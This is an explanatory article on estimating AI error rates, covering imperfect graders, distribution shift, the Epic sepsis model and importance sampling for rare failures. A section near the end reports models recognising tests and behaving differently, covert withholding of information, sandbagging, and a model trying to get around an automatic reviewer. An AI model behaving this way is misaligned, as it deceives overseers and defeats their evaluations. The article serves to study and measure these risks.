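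Comparing two incomplete records can give an estimate of how many incidents both missed. Of Durham's 282 confirmed gunshot incidents, ShotSpotter had detected about 169, and 911 callers had reported about 96 of these, or 57%. If callers also reported 57% of the incidents that ShotSpotter missed, then the 209 incidents they reported are 57% of a total of about 368. So about 86 incidents that police could have confirmed appear in neither record. The real number is probably higher, because loud shots in the open are easier for both microphones and people to hear.

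### One severe error in 100,000 summaries

Pieces, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarizes patients' records. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning that they produce statements that are false or have no basis in the source. Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%, and the chief executive said the company was on track for less than one in a million. The announcement also gave the rate as "<.001". Pieces later came into conflict with Texas over a rate of "<.001%", or fewer than one in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower than the announced 0.1%.

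By the rule of three, supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries, all correctly checked and free of severe hallucinations. A single severe hallucination would raise the number to about 474,000. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but checking enough of them would be difficult. Clinical Trials Arena reports a study of AI medical summaries in which a clinician needed about 92 minutes to label one. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or more than 250 years of full-time work. Searching only for severe errors would be faster but still an enormous job.

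Pieces selects summaries at random, and a second AI model compares them with the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, a spokesperson told Healthcare Dive. A physician then reviews only the flagged summaries and corrects the errors. Under this method, a severe hallucination counts only if the model flags it and the physician recognises it. If together they catch 80% of severe hallucinations, Pieces would need 375,000 screened summaries without a confirmed case to support its claim. If they catch 10%, it would need 3 million. The claim therefore depends on the number of summaries screened and the share of errors caught, but the spokesperson's description includes neither. To measure the share caught, physicians would also have to check summaries that the model had not flagged, or plant known errors and see how many the model finds.

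On 18 September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. His office said that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, at least four of which used the software. Pieces paid no penalty. According to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, the company agreed that for five years it would explain what any advertised accuracy figure means and how it calculated the figure, unless an independent auditor's findings support the claim. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. Paxton's office did not respond when Healthcare Dive asked how it had investigated the company. The public evidence therefore shows that the claim lacked published support, but does not show that it was false.

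Pieces also argued that the industry has no standard for classifying hallucinations in clinical summaries, and the count does depend heavily on the definition. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, gives the example of a note that wrongly says a patient's wife is vomiting. The statement is false but unlikely to affect the patient's care, and a system with more hallucinations may be better if fewer of them do damage. Abridge, another maker of clinical software, calls an unsupported claim "major" if most clinicians would agree that it would probably harm care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. Nobody can compare one company's rate of "major" errors with another's rate of "severe" errors unless the same people grade both.

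In a hospital pilot at Stanford, physicians gave feedback on 100 AI-written summaries and found hallucinations in 2%, inaccuracies in 20% and omissions in 25% (Stanford University, 2026). A developer could therefore call the same software 98% free of hallucinations or 80% accurate. Physicians also disagreed about severity. One thought a summary could cause moderate harm because it omitted that the patient had already finished a course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers saw no risk. Nobody reported severe harm, but finding none in 100 summaries is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, which is 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised. The pilot covered 384 discharges, according to Epocrates, so most of them had no detailed safety feedback.

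Users' corrections are a poor substitute for such feedback, because few edits can mean that readers have missed the errors. In Pieces' 2023 announcement, a hospital's chief medical officer cited the low percentage of edits by clinicians as a sign of quality. At NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, junior doctors edited a smaller share of AI-written summaries than of physician-written ones, yet senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*.

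### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Dividing by r is correct if everything on the list of errors really is an error. But a grader, whether a person or a program, can also reject correct outputs. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of errors that the grader catches, and f the share of correct outputs that it wrongly rejects. The observed error rate then has two parts:

observed = s × e + f × (1 − e)

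Solving for e gives

e = (observed − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. If f is zero, the formula is the same as dividing by r, except that s replaces r. The table applies the formula to an observed error rate of 1.2%.

| Errors caught (s) | Correct outputs rejected (f) | True error rate |
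|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.88% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.25% |

In the last row, 100,000 outputs contain about 253 errors. The grader catches 202 of them but also rejects about 998 correct outputs, so five out of six rejections are wrong. The system's measured accuracy is 98.8%, but its true accuracy is about 99.75%. Unlike under-reporting, which always makes a system look better, bad grading can therefore make a good system look worse than it is.

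The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of s and f, and when errors are rare, f matters most. In the last two rows, f differs by half a percentage point and the true error rate differs by a factor of 3.5. A developer who measures f on 1,000 outputs known to be correct would expect about 5 rejections in one case and 10 in the other, a difference that chance alone can easily produce. If the estimate of f is higher than the observed error rate, the formula gives a negative error rate, a sign that the estimate does not fit the data.

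*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an AI adviser for clinicians in Nairobi, reports that evaluators found hallucinations in 50 of 1,469 responses, or 3.4%, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 4.5%. The interval accounts for sampling variation but not for grading mistakes. For 20 of the 50, the evaluators' comments did not sufficiently explain what was wrong. If all 20 responses were correct, the rate would be 2.0%, which is below the interval. If instead the evaluators were right about all 50 but caught only 80% of the hallucinations, the rate would be 4.3%.

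For a claim of one error in 100,000, almost any f is too large. A grader that rejects just 0.1% of correct outputs would produce about 100 false rejections for every real error. This is a good reason to have a physician review whatever an AI model flags, as Pieces did. The review can bring f close to zero, but it doesn't catch errors the model failed to flag.

### AI models as graders

Because experts are slow and expensive, developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models' outputs. One example is VeriFact, which researchers at Stanford published in December 2025. It checks the statements in an AI-written clinical document against the patient's electronic record, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. A program like this solves the problem of sample size because it can check far more documents than physicians could, but the developer still has to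 find out s and f.

Developers usually estimate f by comparing the AI grader with human experts, but experts make mistakes too. In the study that Clinical Trials Arena describes, an automated checker flagged too many statements but also found errors that the experts had missed. A developer who treats the experts' labels as ground truth counts those discoveries as false rejections, which makes the estimate of f too high and the corrected error rate too low. In the table above, if f is really 0.5% but the experts' oversights make it look like 1%, the developer will report a true error rate of 0.25% instead of 0.88%.

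Errors can also go unrecorded when a developer uses the same detector to remove errors and to count them. Tortus' *Hardening The Shell* describes a system that detects hallucinations in clinical notes, edits them out and verifies each correction. The company counts "hallucination-free" notes with its own AI detector. Suppose that 5% of notes contain a hallucination and the detector catches 80% of them. After the corrections, 1% of notes still contain one, and a second run of the same detector will find few or none of these because it missed them the first time. The measured share of hallucination-free notes would be at or near 100%, when the true share is 99%.

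An AI grader may also misread a document in the same way as the system it grades. In the Nairobi study, the adviser read the abbreviation "FGC" as female genital circumcision, when the clinician meant "fair general condition". A grader that expands the abbreviation in the same way will miss the error. Such correlated errors, which two systems make on the same cases more often than chance, lower s specifically for the mistakes that the system tends to make. A developer who measures s by planting random errors in good documents will not detect this reduction.

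### Faulty answer keys

Many tests of AI systems are graded by comparing each output with a fixed answer key. Where the key is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error and a wrong answer that matches the key counts as correct. Suppose that each question has one right answer and that 3% of the answers in the key are wrong. A system that is always right then scores 97%. A system that scores 99% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 2% of the questions, so its true accuracy is at most 98%. It still ranks above the perfect system. It may have reproduced the key's mistakes because the key was in its training data.

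Some tests have far more faults than that. In τ-bench, which tests how AI agents deal with simulated customers, researchers found flaws in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. If an agent passes 30 of the 50 tasks, it scores 60%, but up to 24 of those passes could be on flawed tasks. It may therefore have passed anywhere from 6 to all 26 of the sound tasks, a success rate of 23% to 100%.

Dropping the flawed tasks solves the grading problem but leaves only 26 tasks. An agent that passes all of them could still have a true error rate of up to 11%, at 95% confidence.

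## When the cases met in use differ from the cases tested

Even a large, perfectly graded test gives the error rate only for the mix of cases that went into it. The overall rate is a weighted sum over kinds of case:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₖeₖ

Each w is the share of one kind of case, and each e is the system's error rate on that kind. Suppose that 95% of the hypothetical system's cases are routine, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 5% are hard, with an error rate of 16.2%. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16.2% = 1%. If hard cases rise to 20% of cases and the system stays the same, the overall rate becomes 0.80 × 0.2% + 0.20 × 16.2% = 3.4%. A million cases a year then produce 34,000 errors instead of 10,000.

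A difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use is called a distribution shift. It can happen when a hospital buys a new scanner or a company enters a new market. For language models, the mix of prompts changes constantly. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports significant shifts in what people type over time, between groups of users and across locations.

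An operator who knows the new mix of cases can recalculate the expected error rate, but only roughly. A test of 1,000 random cases contains about 50 hard ones. If the system gets 8 of them wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate on hard cases runs from 7% to 29%, and the forecast for the new mix runs from 1.6% to 6.0%. The forecast also assumes that the hard cases are no harder than before and that the operator can recognise them. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that the relevant variable may not appear in the text. If a kind of case was absent from the test, the operator has no measured error rate for it.

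### Two error rates that fit the same data

An assessor usually has many new cases but few right answers to them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can estimate the error rate on unlabelled new cases for every kind of shift between old and new cases. Even with perfect knowledge of the old inputs and their right answers, and of the new inputs without theirs, an assessor can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if the assumptions about the shift fix how the right answers depend on those inputs. Anyone who knew that dependence could also build the best possible classifier, so in general estimating accuracy and building that classifier are equally hard.

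Suppose a program raises an alarm whenever a scan shows a spot. In a test on 10,000 patients, it raises 180 alarms, 90 of them correct, and misses 10 sick patients, so it is 99% accurate. At another hospital, it raises 1,160 alarms among 10,000 patients, and nobody yet knows which patients are sick.

The disease may be more common there, while 90% of sick patients and one in 110 healthy ones still have a spot. Statisticians call this label shift. Or more patients may have spots, while half of the patients with one are still sick, which is called covariate shift.

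| | Test | New hospital, label shift | New hospital, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 180 | 1,160 | 1,160 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1,080 | 580 |
| False alarms | 90 | 80 | 580 |
| Misses | 10 | 120 | 9 |
| Error rate | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.9% |

Both explanations fit the scans equally well, so collecting more unlabelled scans would not show which is right. It is also possible that the disease is as rare as before and a new scanner puts spots on healthy patients' scans, in which case the error rate is 10.8%. If we put no limit on what may have changed, any error rate from 0 to 100% fits the scans.

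The proof rules out a universal method, but a few labelled cases can be more informative than any number of unlabelled ones. If doctors examined 20 of the patients with alarms, they would expect to find about 19 sick under label shift and about 10 under covariate shift.

### Estimates based on confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each output, and the simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average those scores. The estimate is correct if the scores are calibrated on the new cases, meaning that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers can correct this using labelled cases from the old conditions, but the correction often fails under new conditions.

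Garg and colleagues use a confidence threshold to estimate the error rate on new cases. They set the threshold so that the share of test cases below it equals the error rate in the test. For a system with a 1% test error rate, 1% of test cases fall below the threshold, and if 4% of new cases do, the estimated error rate is 4%. The cases below the threshold need not be the wrong ones. The method assumes only that the share of cases below the threshold still equals the error rate when conditions change.

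In their experiments, this worked well for some shifts and badly for others. For an image classifier tested on newly collected photographs, the estimate of accuracy was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When familiar categories contained kinds of object absent from training, it was off by 6.6 to 18.3 points, depending on the data set. Average confidence did worse, with errors of 21.6 to 29.9 points. An estimate off by 0.8 points can reveal a large drop in accuracy, but it can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.2%.

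A newer tool, MOVAL, corrects the confidence scores separately for each class, because a single correction for all classes is least accurate for the rare ones. This means it can also estimate how many cases of a disease a model misses. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) report in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that MOVAL reduced estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. They designed it mainly for changes in how images are acquired, such as a different MRI protocol. MOVAL still fits its corrections to labelled cases of the old kind, so the impossibility result applies to it too.

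### Agreement between models

Another approach is to run several models on the new cases and count how often they agree. Suppose that each model is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases and that the models' errors are independent. Two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

A third model adds two more equations of this kind, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. If every pair agrees on 82% of cases, each model is 90% accurate. The equations would also hold if each were 10% accurate, so the assessor must assume that most of the models are better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) extends this idea to models with different rates of misses and false alarms, but it also assumes independent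 errors.

Correlated errors can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose all three models give the same wrong answer on 10% of cases and err independently on the rest. They can then agree on 82% of cases, as before, while each is 80% accurate, so the true error rate is twice the estimate. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tries to prevent this by training groups of checking models to disagree with the original model on suspected errors. Its guarantee holds only if the checkers are either right or diverse on the errors they have not yet found.

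Language models often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge false claims and wrongly accept shares e₁ and e₂ of them. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong on the same case is 0.5% if their errors are independent. It is about 2.1% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.25, the average measured for the text answers of 15 open-weight models. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers lowered the correlation but made little difference to the number of shared errors.

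Newer and stronger models have the same problem. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several versions, for example reworded, reordered or translated. Keeping only consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, so consistency is a sign of correctness, but 60% of the wrong answers would have passed this filter. The two models shared 159 consistent errors, compared with about 45 expected if their errors were independent. Adding more models may not help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models on a panel were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%, compared with fewer than one item expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors.

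Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if the correlation can take any form, a panel's answers are compatible with every error rate from 0 to 100%, however closely they agree, because the panel might answer the same way whatever the truth is. A labelled sample solves this problem too. Suppose it shows that a panel flags at least 80% of wrong outputs and passes at least 97% of correct ones. If the panel flags 5% of new outputs, the paper's bounds put the true error rate between 2.1% and 6.3%.

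Those minimum values must still hold for the new cases. The previous section's correction for an imperfect grader has the same requirement. According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the correction remains unbiased when a system's accuracy changes, provided that the grader treats correct and wrong outputs as it did before.

Some weaker conclusions can be drawn without labels. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them, and Gorbett and colleagues use such contradictions to prove a minimum rate of shared error. A low minimum doesn't show that the true rate is low, because a model can be consistently wrong. It is also easier to rank models than to measure their error rates. *CoEval* (2026) ranked 13 models without labels, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true order. A buyer could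 use such a ranking to choose the best system but still not know how often it fails.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American electronic health records company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

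In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan examined 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and 12% of those alerts were right. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. For every 1,000 stays, these figures imply about 23 correct alerts, 167 false alerts and 47 missed cases. The model therefore classified about 79% of stays correctly, compared with 93% for a program that never raised an alert.

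Besides having different patients, the two evaluations defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one. The original model also used antibiotics as a predictor. It could therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, but a hospital needs the warning before then. Epic disputed the study. Later results varied widely between sites, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction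 Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. This time, later testing supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found 0.82 to 0.92 over 227,091 patient visits to four health systems. On the same visits, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four health systems had adjusted the new model before using it, so the study doesn't show how well the model works without adjustment.

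| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Wong and colleagues think the model is better at predicting sepsis that begins before admission than sepsis that develops in hospital. If so, part of the variation in AUROC comes from the mix of cases, since the two health systems with the most emergency cases also had the highest AUROCs. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied even more. It was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many more patients.

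Even the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so the model caught only about 42% of the total. The study also could not count patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because its definition required cultures and antibiotics.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

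### Models that recognise tests

Testing a language model can itself create a difference between test and use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

Recognising a test affects the measured failure rate only if the model then behaves differently, and there is evidence that some models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. Their training method cut the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions and unawareness increases them,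 so the training may account for only part of the drop.

The measured rate is another weighted sum. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of the cases it classifies as tests and in 2% of all others. If it correctly classifies 80% of test cases, testers will measure a rate of 0.48%. If it misclassifies 5% of real cases as tests, its rate in use is about 1.9%, about four times the measured rate.

Recognising a test can bias the results only through behaviour that the model can change. A model that cannot read an X-ray will not read it any better because it recognises a test, and Epic's sepsis model cannot recognise one. Knowing that a model recognises tests is also not enough to determine the size of the bias, or even its direction, since a model could also do worse in tests on purpose. To measure the bias, testers have to compare the model's behaviour on cases it takes for tests with its behaviour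 on similar cases it takes for real use.

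## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A failure can be absent from a test for two reasons. Engineers may know what it looks like but run too few cases to see it, or nobody may have thought of it. Statisticians can often estimate the probability of a known failure without waiting for it to happen. For unknown failures, they can estimate only how often a new kind will turn up.

Even very rare failures matter when a system has enough users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day. Developers still mostly look for such failures by counting them in tests. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*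 (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, in which the model tried to get around an automatic reviewer in 0.0% of samples. Like any test without an error, such a count gives only an upper limit on the true failure rate.

### Drawing from a version that fails more often

Language models choose their words at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer 9,999 times and a dangerous one the next time. The probability of any particular answer is easy to calculate by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to each successive token (a word or part of a word). The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that count as failures, but there are usually far too many of those to list.

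Importance sampling estimates this sum from a modified version of the model that fails more often. Testers draw n answers from the modified version and check which of them are failures. They then give each failure a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one. The estimate is the total weight divided by n:

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

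Here p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities of answer xᵢ under the original and modified versions, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if xᵢ is a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a model should recommend a dose of 5 mg and almost always does.

| Answer | Original model | Modified version | Weight | Expected number in 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mg (correct) | 99.99% | 72% | 1.39 | 360 |
| 50 mg | 0.006% | 20% | 0.0003 | 100 |
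| 5 g | 0.004% | 8% | 0.0005 | 40 |

The failures have a total weight of 100 × 0.0003 + 40 × 0.0005 = 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, which is the original model's true failure rate. If the testers had drawn 500 answers from the original model, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

The estimate is right on average as long as the modified version can produce every failure that the original can, but a single estimate may be far off. Suppose the original model also answers "5 ml" in 0.09% of cases, and the modified version does so in only 0.001%. The true failure rate is now 0.1%. In about 199 tests out of 200, the 500 draws contain no "5 ml", so the estimate stays near 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate, and the testers have no sign that anything is missing. In the remaining test, one "5 ml" with a weight of 90 pushes the estimate to 18%.

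### The smallest probabilities measured so far

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested importance sampling on five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, using 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when they drew 10,000 answers to each. Importance sampling matched the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method also produced estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 direct samples are too few to check a number that small.

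To check estimates for even rarer events, researchers need ones whose true probability they can find another way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly used whether a particular token appeared in a text. At every step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, including those it doesn't choose. Adding up a token's probabilities gives a precise reference value even if the token never appears. The researchers tested 319 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which have about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

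Their method adjusts the modified version over 300 rounds. In each round, it draws a batch of texts and checks whether a few of them account for most of the total weight. It was tested on 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. After the adjustment, 128 further samples gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 15. An event with a true probability of one in 100 million could therefore be estimated at between one in 1.5 billion and one in 7 million.

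That is crude, but counting is impractical for events this rare. For one group of ten events, getting 95% of estimates within a factor of ten took about 1,100 samples with importance sampling and 92 million with counting. Even with the 300 rounds included, the new method took about 950 times less computation. For an event with a probability of about one in 400, though, it took 59 times as much computation as counting. Yang and colleagues also tried the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026), which edits one text repeatedly and accepts or rejects each change. That method found no events rarer than about one in 100,000, although it had more computing time.

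Reichherzer and colleagues estimate rare failure rates by extending a line instead of using weights. They studied versions of Qwen3-8B that they had trained further to write secure code. In one task, the program must compare two secret strings in a way that always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can reveal part of the secret. This failure typically does not appear in 2,000 attempts. The researchers made a series of model versions in which it becomes steadily more common. Along part of the series, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a nearly straight line. They count failures at one point where failures are common, calculate the slope from how the probability of each observed failure changes along the series, and extend the line back to the model they want to measure.

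In the main example, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at the measured point, which was 5.5 steps away from the security-trained model. If the rate fell threefold with each step, that model would fail about 2.9 times in 10,000. If it fell 3.5-fold, the model would fail about 1.2 times in 10,000, so a small error in the slope changes the estimate considerably. Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000.

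Importance sampling was more accurate than the line for short pieces of code, where the failure takes a single form. For longer functions, it sometimes went wrong in the same two ways as in the dosage example. At one target, two variants of importance sampling gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low because the modified version never produced the failing programs that the real model writes. At another, a single rare failure made one variant's estimate 11 times too high. The line's worst estimate was about eight times too low. The researchers could explain the bad estimates only because they had also counted failures directly, and an auditor using these methods would want to avoid that counting.

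Liu and colleagues' weighted ensembles sample only from the original model, not a modified version, and pause it partway through its answers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look as if they might end in failure. The method replaces these 10 with 500 copies, which together keep the original 1% of the probability, and cuts the other 990 down to 500. The model then finishes each answer separately. If 5 of the copies and none of the other answers end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.01/500, or one in 10,000.

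On one story prompt for the small model TinyStories-33M, their best variant gave an average estimate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, within 1% of the reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Two competing methods, one of them Angell and colleagues', were off by 10% and 35%. The close agreement is partly luck, because the reference rests on about 13 failures in a million direct samples and has a 95% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. Estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, which is larger than the average estimate. For this prompt, one sample from the weighted ensemble was about as informative as two direct samples.

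The method did better on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. In three categories, its errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But these failures had probabilities of at least one in 400, so ordinary counting could have measured them too.

### When a bad estimate gets a good score

Researchers compare such methods by scoring their estimates against known probabilities, and which method ranks best can depend on the score used. The table gives the penalty for three wrong estimates under three common scores. The Itakura–Saito loss is q/p − ln(q/p) − 1, where q is the true probability and p is the estimate.

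| Estimate | Squared relative error | Squared error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | infinite | infinite |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |

Under the first score, a method that always reports zero does far better than one whose estimates are ten times too high. For a safety decision, the high estimates should usually rank better, because a false zero may lead someone to release a dangerous system. Yang and colleagues saw this problem in their tests. The event with the worst estimates, which were widely scattered and mostly too low, showed the largest improvement over counting when they measured squared relative error.

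*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) shows that changing the score can also reverse a ranking. Parulekar and Liu estimated how often a given token would be a model's top choice when the input is random. They used models with one, two and four layers. The tokens' true probabilities, known from about 4.3 billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Two older methods search for inputs that produce the token, but for the rarest tokens they often found none and gave an estimated probability of zero.

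The other two methods use the model's internal activations. One systematically overestimates, especially for the rarest tokens. The authors' method is closer to the truth on average, but its estimates are more scattered. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, measured in powers of ten, the authors' method scored best at all three model sizes. With the Itakura–Saito loss, the method that overestimates scored best because that loss penalizes underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that lets the user set the relative penalty for overestimates and underestimates and gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty.

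A good score on known events doesn't guarantee a good score on a new one. An auditor who doesn't know the new failure's true probability can't compute any of these scores for it, and has to assume the method will work as well on it as it did on the test events.

### From one prompt to a whole deployment

Most of these methods estimate the failure probability for one fixed prompt, but a deployed system receives millions of different prompts, and small changes in wording can greatly change that probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for the original wording would have been almost useless for judging the risk from people who phrase the request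 differently.

The worst prompts may also be too rare to appear in the test. If one prompt in 100,000 has a high probability of failure, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, but a deployment with a million prompts is almost certain to include one.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small test to the worst in a much larger deployment. They estimate a failure probability p for each test prompt and convert it into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at high scores. They fit a line to the highest scores in the test and extend it.

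Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts fails with probability 10⁻³ and the tenth worst with probability 10⁻⁶. The tenth worst of 1,000 is roughly as bad as the expected worst of 100, so a tenfold increase in prompts has halved the exponent. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 prompts will fail with probability 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 with probability 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18%. A tester could then predict a serious problem in use even though no test prompt failed more than once in 1,000 attempts.

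The researchers used 900 queries to forecast misuse risks for 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such a forecast can warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear, but it is much too rough to show that a system meets a numerical safety limit.

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast by using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the researchers split the requests at random, so versions of the same 309 requests were in both groups. This makes the task easier than predicting what new users will ask.

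### What the estimates leave out

All these methods need an exact definition of the failure and, because nobody can read every answer, a program that recognises it. Grading mistakes are especially damaging in importance sampling. In the dosage example, each correct answer has a weight of 1.39, so if the grader wrongly flags one of the 360 correct answers, it adds 1.39/500, or 0.28 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

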